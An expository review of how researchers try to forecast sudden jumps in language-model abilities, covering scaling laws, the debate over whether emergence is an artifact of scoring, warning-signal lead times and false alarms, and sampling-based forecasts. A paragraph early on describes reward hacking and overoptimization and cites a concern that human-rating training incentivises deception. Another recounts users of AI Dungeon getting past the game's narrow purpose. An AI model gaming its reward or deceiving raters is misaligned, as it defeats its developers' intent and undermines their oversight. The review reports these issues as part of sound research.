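# Forecasting sudden changes in AI behavior from gradually changing measurements

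## What an apparent discontinuity is, and what predicting one requires

An apparent discontinuity in an AI system, or jump, is a sharp change in a measured behavior over a small change in the system's size, training or use. Forecasting a jump means stating in advance when it will happen, and most attempts do this by tracking another quantity that changes gradually. Researchers have tried to forecast when models will gain abilities such as arithmetic, when networks will go from memorizing their training examples to generalizing, and when models will start to exploit flaws in the score used to reward them in training.

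A standard example comes from GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). OpenAI trained eight versions, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives their scores on three-digit addition. Every version below 6 billion parameters got fewer than 1 percent of the sums right, the 13-billion version got 8 percent, and the largest got 80 percent. The accuracy of the small versions would have done little to help a researcher predict this jump. Their scores form a flat line under 1 percent, and extending that line to 175 billion parameters gives another score near zero.

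A different measurement on the same models behaved much better. Cross-entropy loss is the average negative log probability that a model gives to the correct next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. If the model gave the correct token a probability of one half, the loss on that token is 0.69; if it gave one in twenty, the loss is 3.0. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that this loss follows a scaling law, a fitted formula relating a measured outcome to model size, data or compute. For models with ample data and training, their law for size is

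L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076, with N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10^13,

where N is the number of parameters (leaving out those that only encode the vocabulary). Each doubling of N multiplies the loss by about 0.95. Going from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters should, on this formula, lower the loss from about 1.95 to about 1.60, which raises the typical probability on the correct token from roughly 14 to roughly 20 percent. The GPT-3 team extended the corresponding trend in compute by two more orders of magnitude and found only small deviations from it.

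The loss fell gradually along a predicted curve while accuracy on addition rose tenfold. Ganguli and colleagues explain that the loss is an average over text in which any single task is only a tiny part, so performance on that task can change quickly without noticeably changing the average, much as daily weather varies more than a season's mean.

### Four quantities along which behavior jumps

In the GPT-3 case, the quantity is model scale, meaning parameters or training compute. Gopher, a DeepMind language model, is another case. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing earns 25 percent, the versions of Gopher under 6 billion parameters scored below 30 percent and the 280-billion version scored 60 percent. Those sizes differ by a factor of almost fifty, so scores could easily have risen steeply but continuously between them. *Observational Scaling Laws and the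 Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) makes the same criticism of much of the early evidence. A smooth S-shaped curve can look like a break when it is measured with five models spread over many orders of magnitude, which is one reason to call these discontinuities "apparent".

Jumps also occur within the training of one model. Training adjusts the parameters in many small steps, and engineers save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. Plotting a behavior across checkpoints sometimes shows a long flat stretch followed by an abrupt change, as in grokking, where a network that has already memorized its training data suddenly begins to generalize. The timing depends partly on the random seed, which fixes the initial parameters and other chance elements of a run. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small networks that differed only in their seeds,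 and the same ability appeared as early as step 5,650 and as late as step 7,400.

The third quantity is the amount of optimization against a reward. After learning to predict text, many language models go through further training to raise a numerical score for their outputs, which stands in for what the developers want. Past some amount of optimization, the score can keep rising while the outputs get no closer to what the developers want (overoptimization), or the model may start earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task (reward hacking). In 2021, Steinhardt wrote in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* that he expected training on human ratings to strengthen the incentive for deception, and better abilities to make deception more feasible. He presented this as a worry about future systems and gave no measurements.

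Finally, a model that hasn't changed can show new behavior after release because it is used many more times. Suppose it does something harmful once in a million queries. A developer who runs 10,000 tests has a 99 percent chance of never seeing it, but ten million users asking one question each should see it about ten times. Users also try kinds of input that the developer never tested. Ganguli and colleagues describe AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on GPT-3, whose players found inputs that made it discuss any subject they liked. A product with a narrow purpose thus gave them general access to the underlying model.

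### Emergence and phase transitions

The literature mostly discusses jumps as "emergence", a word with two uses that are easily confused. Steinhardt uses it to mean a qualitative change in behavior that results from varying a quantity. He reserves "phase transition" for changes that happen quickly at some threshold, as when ice melts. Emergence in his sense can be slow, so a skill that builds up over a thousandfold increase in scale still counts if the large model does something qualitatively different from the small one.

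In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) define an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, and most later work repeats this definition. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, points out in an explainer that the definition leaves out both suddenness and unpredictability, although Wei and colleagues plainly intend both. In their examples, performance stays near random up to a critical scale and is well above random after it, a pattern they call a phase transition. They also hold that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

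That last claim is the disputed one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the 2022 definition but reports that others contest the suddenness, because an all-or-nothing score can make gradual improvement look like a jump. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability that climbs steadily under a finer metric should still count as emergent. For forecasting, the label matters less than whether anyone had the finer metric before the jump.

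### Explaining a jump afterwards and forecasting it

Forecasters need the finer metric as an underlying metric, a quantity that changes gradually while the behavior they want to predict seems to jump. A link function is the rule that converts the underlying metric into that behavior. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simple one. Let Z be a continuous score for a model of a given size, and let a test count a success whenever Z exceeds a threshold τ. The measured ability is then the probability that Z > τ.

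Suppose, for example, that Z varies from question to question along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, that its mean starts at 0 and rises by 1 with every tenfold increase in model size, and that τ is 3. The pass rates at successive sizes are then about 0.1, 2, 16, 50, 84 and 98 percent. The mean of Z rises by the same amount each time, but the pass rate rises by only about 2 percentage points from the first model to the second, compared with 34 from the third to the fourth.

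Finding a metric that changes gradually after seeing a jump helps explain the jump, and may show that nothing inside the model changed abruptly, but it does not necessarily make it possible to forecast one. Wei and colleagues measured cross-entropy loss on six tasks that they had classed as emergent, and found that the loss was already improving in small models whose accuracy was near random. They reported that this did not enable them to predict the scale at which the abilities would appear. CSET similarly points out that the researchers who later argued that emergence was a product of scoring devised their smooth metrics only after the jumps were known.

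After a jump, a researcher can try many candidate metrics and keep one that happened to move early, whereas a forecaster has to choose a metric beforehand. For some behaviors, it is hard to think of even one candidate. CSET gives the example of a RAND Corporation experiment in which teams with and without a language model spent hundreds of hours drafting plans for a biological attack, which RAND then compared. No easily measured quantity is known to rise steadily as models approach the point where they would make such plans significantly better.

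An explanation can also fit all the data so far and still lead to a wrong forecast. Given one worked example, GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. As Wei and colleagues recount, the GPT-3 team suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. This explanation was reasonable in 2020, and a forecaster who accepted it would have expected no improvement from further scaling. But PaLM, which lacked the suggested redesign, later beat chance when Google scaled it to 540 billion parameters.

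### What a forecast needs

Predicting a jump from a gradual measurement requires a metric chosen beforehand, a trend in that metric that continues past the last observation, a known link function, and a known threshold. A mistake in any one of these can make the forecast wrong.

The metric has to be specific to the behavior being predicted. Overall loss was the best-understood gradually changing quantity in 2020, but it averages over all kinds of text, so knowing its value at 175 billion parameters is not enough to determine any measure specific to addition.

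Extrapolation assumes, partly on faith, that a trend will continue. The scaling law for loss has an excellent record, but *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) describes why loss falls as a power law as an open question, and Kaplan and colleagues note that their curves must flatten before the loss reaches zero. A small error in slope can also produce a large prediction error over a long extrapolation. If the mean score in the invented example rises by 0.8 points per tenfold increase in size instead of 1, a model must be between five and six times larger than predicted to pass half the time.

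An error in the link function can instead make a forecast wrong about how abruptly the pass rate rises. If the spread of scores in the same example were half as large, the pass rate would still reach 50 percent at the same model size. But the model one step smaller would pass 2 percent of the time instead of 16, so anyone watching the pass rate would have almost no warning of the rise.

In the example, raising the threshold τ from 3 to 4 moves the jump to models ten times larger. A second threshold is the level of performance at which observers agree that the event has happened. Wei and colleagues say GPT-3 acquired three-digit arithmetic at 13 billion parameters, a size at which Ganguli and colleagues report 8 percent accuracy on addition. That is well above random but too low for practical use. Unless they had fixed the level in advance, two forecasters could name sizes more than a factor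 of ten apart and each claim to have been right. A threshold in parameters also does not carry over between training recipes. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA, another Google model, stayed near random with more than twice as many parameters.

Climate scientists have long faced a similar problem in trying to warn of tipping points from gradual signals. As a stable system drifts toward a tipping point, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances. In the simplest case, theory supplies the threshold, because the recovery rate reaches zero exactly where stability ends. The method still needs strong assumptions. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) lists these as the right kind of tipping point, small and simple noise, enough good data, and an outside pressure that changes slowly and in a consistent direction.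 If these assumptions fail, the method can miss events or give false warnings, and it is often unclear how to check them. For most abilities of language models, there is no comparable theory for identifying the value of the underlying metric that marks the jump.

### Scoring a forecast

The prediction "this ability will appear eventually" can never turn out wrong. Du Plessis and colleagues argue that nobody can measure the skill of a prediction that has no time horizon, and the same holds for a prediction about AI that doesn't specify a model size, training step or number of uses. Judging a forecast that specifies one of these requires both its lead time, which is how long before the event it is issued, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of runs without the event in which a warning is issued anyway.

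An alarm's lead time and its false alarm rate are each easy to perfect at the expense of the other. An alarm that goes off at the first step of every training run has the longest possible lead time but is worthless, while one that goes off only when the ability is already visibly emerging will rarely be false but comes too late to be useful.

Howe's experiments show that two warning signals can rank training runs equally well but give very different amounts of notice. The experiments tracked induction, a network's ability to continue a sequence that it has seen earlier in the same text. One signal came from an internal component that forms before induction does, and the other came from the training loss crossing a set level. Both ranked the 30 runs from earliest to latest with a rank correlation of 0.977, but the internal signal fired a median of 975 steps ahead and the loss signal only 50.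 Howe calls the loss signal a nowcast because it detects the jump while the jump is under way.

The internal signal also gave false alarms. Howe built an artificial language in which the same component was useful for another purpose, and trained ten networks in it that had no way of acquiring induction. The signal fired in all ten. When Howe also required a behavioral signal at the same moment, none of the ten runs produced a false alarm. But with so few runs, even a true false-alarm rate of one in four would give that result about one time in twenty. The work is also a single-author preprint on one ability in very small networks. Howe still seems right to require runs in which the ability never arrives, because the false-alarm rate can't be measured without them. Howe concedes that developers of the largest models have one run each and no such runs to compare it with.

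How many false alarms are tolerable depends on how rare the event is. Suppose that 2 training runs in 100 will show some dangerous behavior, and that an alarm goes off for both of them and for 5 percent of the others. About five of its roughly seven alarms will be false. Acting on these alarms is worthwhile if the response is an extra day of testing, but probably not if it is abandoning the run. Du Plessis and colleagues add that a warning has no value when the response has no downside, since one should respond with or without it.

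A prediction has to come early enough for somebody to respond, and a lead time measured in training steps or parameters is useful only once converted into days or months. A thousand steps may be enough warning for an engineer who can pause the run. Steinhardt estimated in 2021 that new abilities took between six months and five years to go from nascent to ubiquitous, while institutions often needed years or decades to respond to a new technology.

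## How scoring can turn gradual improvement into a jump

GPT-3's loss fell gradually while its accuracy on three-digit addition went from 8 to 80 percent. One explanation is that the jump came from the way researchers marked the answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) modeled this explanation mathematically and tested it in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They claim that, given the same answers from the same models, an ability can seem to appear suddenly under one marking rule and improve steadily under another. The marking rule is then the link function, and the underlying metric is the model's chance of getting each token right. The paper won an outstanding-paper award at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and much of the later argument about emergence responds to it.

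### From falling loss to exact-match accuracy

The derivation starts from a scaling law. Suppose that in a family of models the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters N:

loss(N) = (c / N)^a,

where c and a are positive constants. Since the loss on a token is −log p, where p is the model's probability for the correct token,

p(N) = exp(−(c / N)^a).

This probability rises smoothly toward 1 as N grows. Now suppose that a grader gives credit only when an answer of L tokens matches the reference exactly. If every token has the same chance p of being correct, independently of the others, then

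accuracy(N) ≈ p^L = exp(−L × (c / N)^a).

A grader could count mistakes instead. The token edit distance between two answers is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. Its expected value is about L × (1 − p), so it improves in direct proportion to p. For an answer of ten tokens, the two rules give very different pictures of the same models:

| Chance p that a token is correct | Loss per token | Expected wrong tokens out of 10 | Chance that all 10 are correct |
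|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

When p goes from 0.5 to 0.7, the model makes two fewer mistakes per answer and its exact-match accuracy rises by less than 3 percentage points. When p goes from 0.7 to 0.9, it again makes two fewer mistakes, but accuracy rises by 32 points.

The formula also implies that longer answers need larger models. Suppose the loss halves with every tenfold increase in size, and the smallest model has p = 0.5. Accuracy on ten-token answers is then about 0.1, 3, 18, 42 and 65 percent as size increases tenfold at each step. Models a tenth as large do equally well on five-token answers. In general, making an answer k times as long multiplies the size needed for a given accuracy by k^(1/a). *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold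 Theory of Emergence* (Alpay and Alakkad, 2026) derives the same factor for answers made up of several fields that must all be right. Alpay and Alakkad also tested a panel of recent models. Exact-match scores stayed near zero until a single system succeeded, while a graded score rose smoothly. Because only one system succeeded, this result illustrates the formula more than it tests it.

Schaeffer and colleagues concede that tokens are not really independent. For instance, a mistake in carrying can spoil several digits at once. This dependence weakens the effect. If a model always got either the whole answer right or every token wrong, exact-match accuracy would equal the per-token accuracy, p, and exact-match scoring would not make improvement look more sudden.

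Multiple-choice tests can also produce a jump, even when the answer is a single token. The usual rule gives one point if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option and zero otherwise. On a question with two options, a model that raises the probability of the correct one from 0.49 to 0.51 goes from no credit to full credit. Its squared error, (1 − p)^2, where p is the probability of the correct option, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24.

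### Rare successes that small tests miss

According to the formula, small models should succeed occasionally, yet published curves often show them at zero. The second part of the explanation is that the tests had too few questions to register rare successes. A test of n questions can't measure accuracy in steps finer than 1/n. The model in the top row of the table gets a ten-token answer right about once in a thousand attempts, so it has about a 90 percent chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. On 10,000 questions, it would get about ten right, and a researcher could see that it was ten times as accurate as a model that got one right.

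Testing few model sizes makes the jump look even sharper. Schaeffer and colleagues had access to only four versions of GPT-3, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, and most of the rise in accuracy occurs between those two.

### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

In the first test, Schaeffer and colleagues had these four models multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. The model of scoring predicted that a linear metric would show steady improvement, that more test questions would reveal nonzero accuracy in the small models, and that accuracy would fall roughly geometrically as answers got longer.

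All three predictions held, at least by eye. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits stayed low and then jumped under exact match, but the same outputs improved steadily when the researchers scored them by token edit distance. After generating more questions, they found that even the smallest model did better than chance.

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci criticize this experiment in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, first for using edit distance to measure arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. If each digit is one token, 2724 and 9725 are both one edit away from the correct answer, although the first is wrong by 7,000 and the second by 1. Edit distance therefore shows that larger models produce more of the right digits, but not that they are getting better at arithmetic in any other sense.

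Their second complaint is that the logarithmic vertical axis in the plots of the enlarged tests makes a rise from under 10 percent to nearly 100 percent look unremarkable. Berti and colleagues are right that the jump in ordinary accuracy is still there, as the formula predicts, although a logarithmic axis is sensible for checking whether small models score exactly zero. The claim in the caption under these plots that emergent abilities "evaporate" with better statistics is too strong. They also point out that the paper reports only a qualitative match between formula and data, without error bounds or statistical tests, and four model sizes could hardly support more.

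### Jumps across BIG-Bench

The second test used BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks on which several companies had published results. Jumps that came from the models should appear under any reasonable metric, while jumps that came from scoring should appear mainly under nonlinear or discontinuous metrics.

Schaeffer and colleagues first used an automatic "emergence score", which divides the difference between the best and worst results in a model family by the typical change between neighboring model sizes. At most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence. They then checked a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand. The jumps in that list appeared under only four metrics, and more than 92 percent of them appeared under just two, exact match and the all-or-nothing multiple-choice grade.

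Berti and colleagues think the automatic count was too strict. They say a case qualified only if its emergence score was above 100. Four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent would get a score of 8.5, though most people would call that a jump. This criticism doesn't affect the count from Wei's list. The 92 percent figure has a different weakness because it depends on how often people use those two metrics. If nine tenths of all tasks used them, nine tenths of the jumps would appear under them even if scoring had no effect on whether jumps appeared.

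A stronger test keeps the task and the outputs fixed and changes only the metric. The researchers could do this for LaMDA, whose outputs are available through BIG-Bench. They chose tasks on which LaMDA's performance had jumped under the multiple-choice grade, and the jumps disappeared when they rescored the same outputs with the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for the rest), so lower is better.

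*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) raises a serious objection to this result. On a test with four options per question, each correct equally often, a model that is always certain of the first option has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25 percent scores 0.75. Neither model's answers depend on the question, so a model can improve steadily from 1.5 to 0.75 just by becoming less overconfident. Du and colleagues calculated the guessing baseline for the four LaMDA tasks in the published figure and found that only the largest model beat it.

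Their calculation relies on a guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues normalized the scores. If it is right, most of the smooth curve shows models approaching chance performance, and the ability still appears only in the largest model. Berti and colleagues add that one of the four tasks showed no jump under the original metric either. The LaMDA result therefore supports the argument less strongly than the arithmetic experiment does.

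### Making jumps in image models

For the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create jumps where nobody had reported any. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, on a standard set of small photographs. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then defined a new metric, the share of images whose error was below a fixed cutoff. With a suitable cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly as the networks grew.

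The researchers got similar results by counting a success only when several answers were all correct. Transformers (the type of network behind most language models) improved gradually when scored on classifying single handwritten characters, but abruptly when they had to classify three in a row correctly. A simpler network for recognizing digits behaved the same way.

These experiments prove that the choice of metric can be enough to produce a jump, but they can't establish whether it produced any particular jump in a language model. The paper claims only that some reported emergent abilities look like products of the analysis, and it explicitly does not rule out real ones.

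### When only complete success counts

Wei, who led the work that drew attention to emergent abilities, responded in the blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He accepts that some jumps become smooth under another metric but denies that this makes them unimportant. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but Wei sees little use in giving it partial credit and considers any rule for doing so arbitrary.

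Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* uses almost the same example to argue for partial credit, since 376 is a much better answer to 100 + 278 than −9.34 is. Both points seem correct, because partial credit helps a researcher find out whether a model is getting closer to being able to add, while exact match is a better guide to whether anyone can use it as a calculator. Schaeffer and colleagues say that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and that they know of no research on whether human judgments of quality have thresholds too.

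In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, Barak (2023) compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-meter hurdle. The athlete jumps gradually higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Barak agrees that many jumps in AI have this form, but denies that they are all mirages. Many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, require a model to get a long series of steps right, and one mistake can ruin everything after it.

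By the p^L formula, a model that gets each step of a 100-step task right 95 percent of the time completes the task in 0.6 percent of attempts. At 99 percent per step, it succeeds in 37 percent of attempts, and at 99.9 percent, in 90 percent. For someone who needs the whole task done, going from useless to mostly reliable is a real change, even though accuracy on the individual steps improved smoothly.

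Addition divides neatly into digits, but Barak argues that researchers may not know how to break many other tasks into simpler, predictable components, especially before any model has solved them. This is his more damaging point for forecasters, because without known steps they can't measure p or set the exponent L. He concludes that even with a perfect forecast of a model's loss, they might not know which tasks the model could solve that one trained with a tenth of the compute could not.

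### A threshold that remains under continuous metrics

Du and colleagues also ran the experiments that most directly challenge the claim that better metrics remove emergence. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. They plotted performance on twelve tests against pretraining loss, which measures the models' prediction error on the training text, instead of against model size.

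Checkpoints with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever the size of the model. On eight of the tests, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. These four were MMLU, a Chinese counterpart, C-Eval, and a set of school mathematics problems, GSM8K, in English and in Chinese translation.

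Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for MMLU and C-Eval using the probability assigned to the correct option and the Brier score, and the turning point remained. The Brier score improved before that point, but only to 0.75, the score for uniform guessing. Performance climbs gradually after the turning point, so the curve has a kink rather than a jump, but extrapolation still fails because the curve is flat beforehand.

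Some of the people who had proposed the mirage explanation replied in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). The paper followed individual multiple-choice questions through each stage of scoring, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. The first stage was the log probability that a model assigned to the correct answer out of everything it could have written. On ARC Challenge, a test of school science, this log probability had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute on about 90 percent of the questions.

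The next stage of scoring compares the correct option with the wrong ones by dividing its probability by the total for all the options. After this step, only about 40 percent of the questions still had a correlation above 0.75. Switching to the Brier score made little difference, and converting to accuracy weakened the correlation further.

A multiple-choice score also depends on how the model divides probability among the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.4. If it divides the remaining 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly, but if it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. Both of the continuous metrics that Du and colleagues used also involve the wrong options, so they could show a threshold even if the probability of the correct answer grew smoothly.

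Xia and colleagues found that the probability of correct options on BIG-Bench rose steadily. In a later study, Du and colleagues argue against relying on this smooth measure, because the probability of wrong options rose too, and the two began to separate only near the end of training. On their view, a model can answer a multiple-choice question only once it can tell right options from wrong ones, and a rising probability for all the options may only reflect growing familiarity with that kind of text.

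The two groups agree on much of the evidence but disagree about which quantity counts as the ability. Whichever group is right, the 2024 results make forecasting harder, because the quantity that scales predictably isn't enough to determine the score. The Brier score, which the 2023 paper had offered as a remedy, does not restore predictability.

The format of the questions may explain part of Du's threshold. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, describes two ways to pose a multiple-choice question. In one, the model sees lettered options and must produce a letter. In the other, the tester substitutes each option into the text and checks which one the model assigns the highest probability. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on a family of open models, smaller models with no training beyond pretraining need the second format, while larger ones can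 use letters. A model could therefore score at chance on MMLU with lettered options because it can't yet connect answers to letters, even if it would score above chance in the second format.

Du and colleagues did not test this possibility, and their data give some reason to doubt that it is the full explanation. A reading-comprehension test with similar prompts improved from the start, and GSM8K showed the same threshold even though it is not multiple choice. But GSM8K requires a model to reach an exact answer through several steps, so the p^L effect could be responsible there, and the researchers did not try continuous metrics on it.

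### Jumps in the loss itself

The mirage explanation assumes that the loss on a task falls smoothly. Wei gives an apparent counterexample, a BIG-Bench task that asks for words in the International Phonetic Alphabet. He found a large kink in the cross-entropy loss as well as in the usual scores. The choice of scoring rule can't explain the kink in the loss, because the mirage explanation derives the scores from the loss. Wei also shows tasks on which several metrics that award partial credit all rise sharply at the same model size.

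Partial credit alone does not make a metric smooth. Berti and colleagues cite a jump that Steinhardt found in French-to-English translation, measured by BLEU, which scores a translation on the runs of words it shares with a reference. BLEU takes a geometric mean over runs of one, two, three and four words, so a zero for any length makes the whole score zero. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a three-word output that matches its reference perfectly scores 0 because it contains no run of four words. In their simulations, a slightly higher error rate per token makes BLEU fall steeply, so the translation jump can't count as evidence against their argument.

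Other sudden rises may be due to chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families, or about 88,000 combinations (the paper gives the total as roughly a million). Someone who searches that many curves for sudden rises will probably find a few caused by noise.

Controlled experiments are more convincing than a search through published curves. Berti and colleagues describe one by Gu and colleagues (2025), who trained models on web text mixed with a small set of invented biographies. When the share of biographies in the mixture was below a critical level, a model memorized almost none of their content, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. A similar transition occurred as model size increased. Both transitions appeared in the loss on held-out text, a continuous metric.

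The survey also reports contrary evidence from a large study. Sun and Wang (2025) analyzed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. We would expect this result if earlier jumps came from comparing only a few model sizes. But the models came from many developers with different training methods. If each model family jumped at a different size, pooling them would still produce a gradual curve.

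Wei's other examples include tasks on which performance gets worse over several model sizes and then rises steeply. The p^L formula can't produce this pattern, because if p always rises, so does p^L. A multiple-choice test could produce it if a tempting wrong answer gained probability faster than the right one at first. A claimed jump is more convincing if it still appears after changes to the metric, prompt and question difficulty. *From Approximation to Emergence* proposes these three checks, among others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, concludes that metric choice explains some reported cases but not all. It describes as an open question which of the rest reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms.

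### From explanation to prediction

The scoring explanation fits arithmetic well enough to suggest a forecasting method. If accuracy is exp(−L × (c / N)^a), its negative logarithm falls as a power of N for any L, so two measurements determine the whole curve. A curve fitted to GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition at 6 and 13 billion parameters (about 1 and 8 percent) gives 72 percent at 175 billion, close to the actual 80 percent.

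This calculation was made in hindsight, on a case known to suit the formula, and it is sensitive to small differences in accuracy. If the 6-billion version's true accuracy were 0.5 percent, the forecast would be 81 percent, and if it were 1.5 percent, the forecast would be 63 percent. The method needs tests large enough to tell such small accuracies apart. Schaeffer and colleagues similarly recommend using continuous or linear metrics for forecasting where possible, and otherwise collecting a lot of test data. But their own predictions were about existing models that they rescored, not about an untested model.

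For other tasks, the missing information is harder to get. For multiple-choice tests, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend to each wrong option of each question. They found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, which offers some hope. But for any given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and they leave open whether anyone can extrapolate these trends accurately.

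Besides their three main models, Du and colleagues trained 28 smaller runs, none on more than 500 billion tokens, and all of these scored close to chance on MMLU, C-Eval and both versions of GSM8K. A researcher who had only the smaller runs could have predicted a larger model's loss from a scaling law, but could not have learned from their scores that the loss threshold was 2.2. That threshold also doesn't carry over to other models, because loss depends on the training text and on how a developer divides it into tokens.

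Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the 2023 paper doesn't explain which metrics will show abrupt improvement or when, and that in this sense the abilities are still unpredictable. According to Wei, a solution would use the accuracy and loss of several small models to predict a large model's loss, then convert that loss into exact-match accuracy. When he wrote his reply, he had seen no substantial evidence that this worked. But researchers have since used continuous metrics to forecast performance on several benchmarks across model sizes, and *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reviews this work.

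## Predicting the model size at which an ability will appear

To make the kind of forecast Wei described, a researcher fits a curve to the losses of several small models, extends it to a larger model that nobody has trained, and converts the predicted loss into a score.

Converting per-token accuracy into a task success rate can turn a small error into a large one. Suppose a task requires 20 correct tokens in a row, and the curve implies that the larger model will get each token right with probability 0.90. If the tokens are independent, the forecast success rate is 0.90^20, or 12 percent. If the true probability is 0.93, the model will succeed 23 percent of the time, almost twice as often as forecast.

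The researcher predicted a loss of 0.105 per token, and the true value was 0.073. For an answer of L tokens, an error of δ in the loss per token changes the predicted success rate by a factor of exp(Lδ). The same error therefore changes the forecast by a factor of 1.9 for a 20-token answer and about 27 for a 100-token one. If the loss halves with every tenfold increase in model size, the error also makes the researcher overestimate the size needed for a 23 percent success rate by a factor of about three and a half.

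OpenAI reported an early success with such forecasts. According to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 extrapolated the average log pass rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with a thousand times less compute. The average rose steadily, although success on some individual problems didn't. But the smaller models could already solve some of these problems, so their scores showed a trend.

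When small models score near zero, a curve fitted to their scores can rise at almost any model size. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. The curve predicted a score close to 100 percent for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12 percent.

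### Sampling until a model succeeds

One way to get a trend from weak models is to let them try each question many more times. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a procedure called PassUntil, in which a model keeps answering the same question until it has passed a fixed number of times, r. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 and usually stopped after about 100,000 attempts. With r set to 1, a question that a model first solves on its 50,000th attempt gets a success rate of 0.00002, whereas an ordinary test would almost certainly record zero.

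They derive essentially the same formula for the trend as Schaeffer's, an exponential of a power of model size, with two constants that depend on the task. Under this formula, log(−log(success rate)) falls linearly with the logarithm of size, so a researcher can fit a straight line to results from small models and extend it to larger ones.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and the other on a mixture of code and general text. They used the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast how often the largest would succeed at HumanEval and two BIG-Bench tasks, Date Understanding and Emoji Movie, which asks what film a string of emoji represents.

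| Task and model series | Actual success rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast question by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, series 1 | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, series 2 | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, series 2 | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, series 2 | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The simpler forecast extrapolates the average success rate across all the questions to larger models. The other fits a separate curve to each question, because the success rate may approach 100 percent on easy questions while it is still near zero on hard ones. The small models answered some questions correctly too rarely for Hu and colleagues to fit a curve. For these, they predicted the larger model's loss on the reference answer and converted it into a success rate, using the relationship between the two that they had found on easier questions.

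The abstract highlights the first row, where the question-by-question forecast was off by only 0.05 percent of the true value, the best of four results. On Emoji Movie, the same method missed by 19 percent and did worse than the simpler forecast. The extrapolation was also short, since the target model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest model in the fit. That is about 2.6 times the compute, because training text grew with model size. On Date Understanding and Emoji Movie, the target still failed more than 99 percent of the time, so these results support the formula at low success rates but don't show that it can predict a jump.

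PassUntil takes a lot of compute for the abilities that are hardest to detect, because finding one success at a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes 100,000 attempts on average. It also doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, because a model can pass by guessing.

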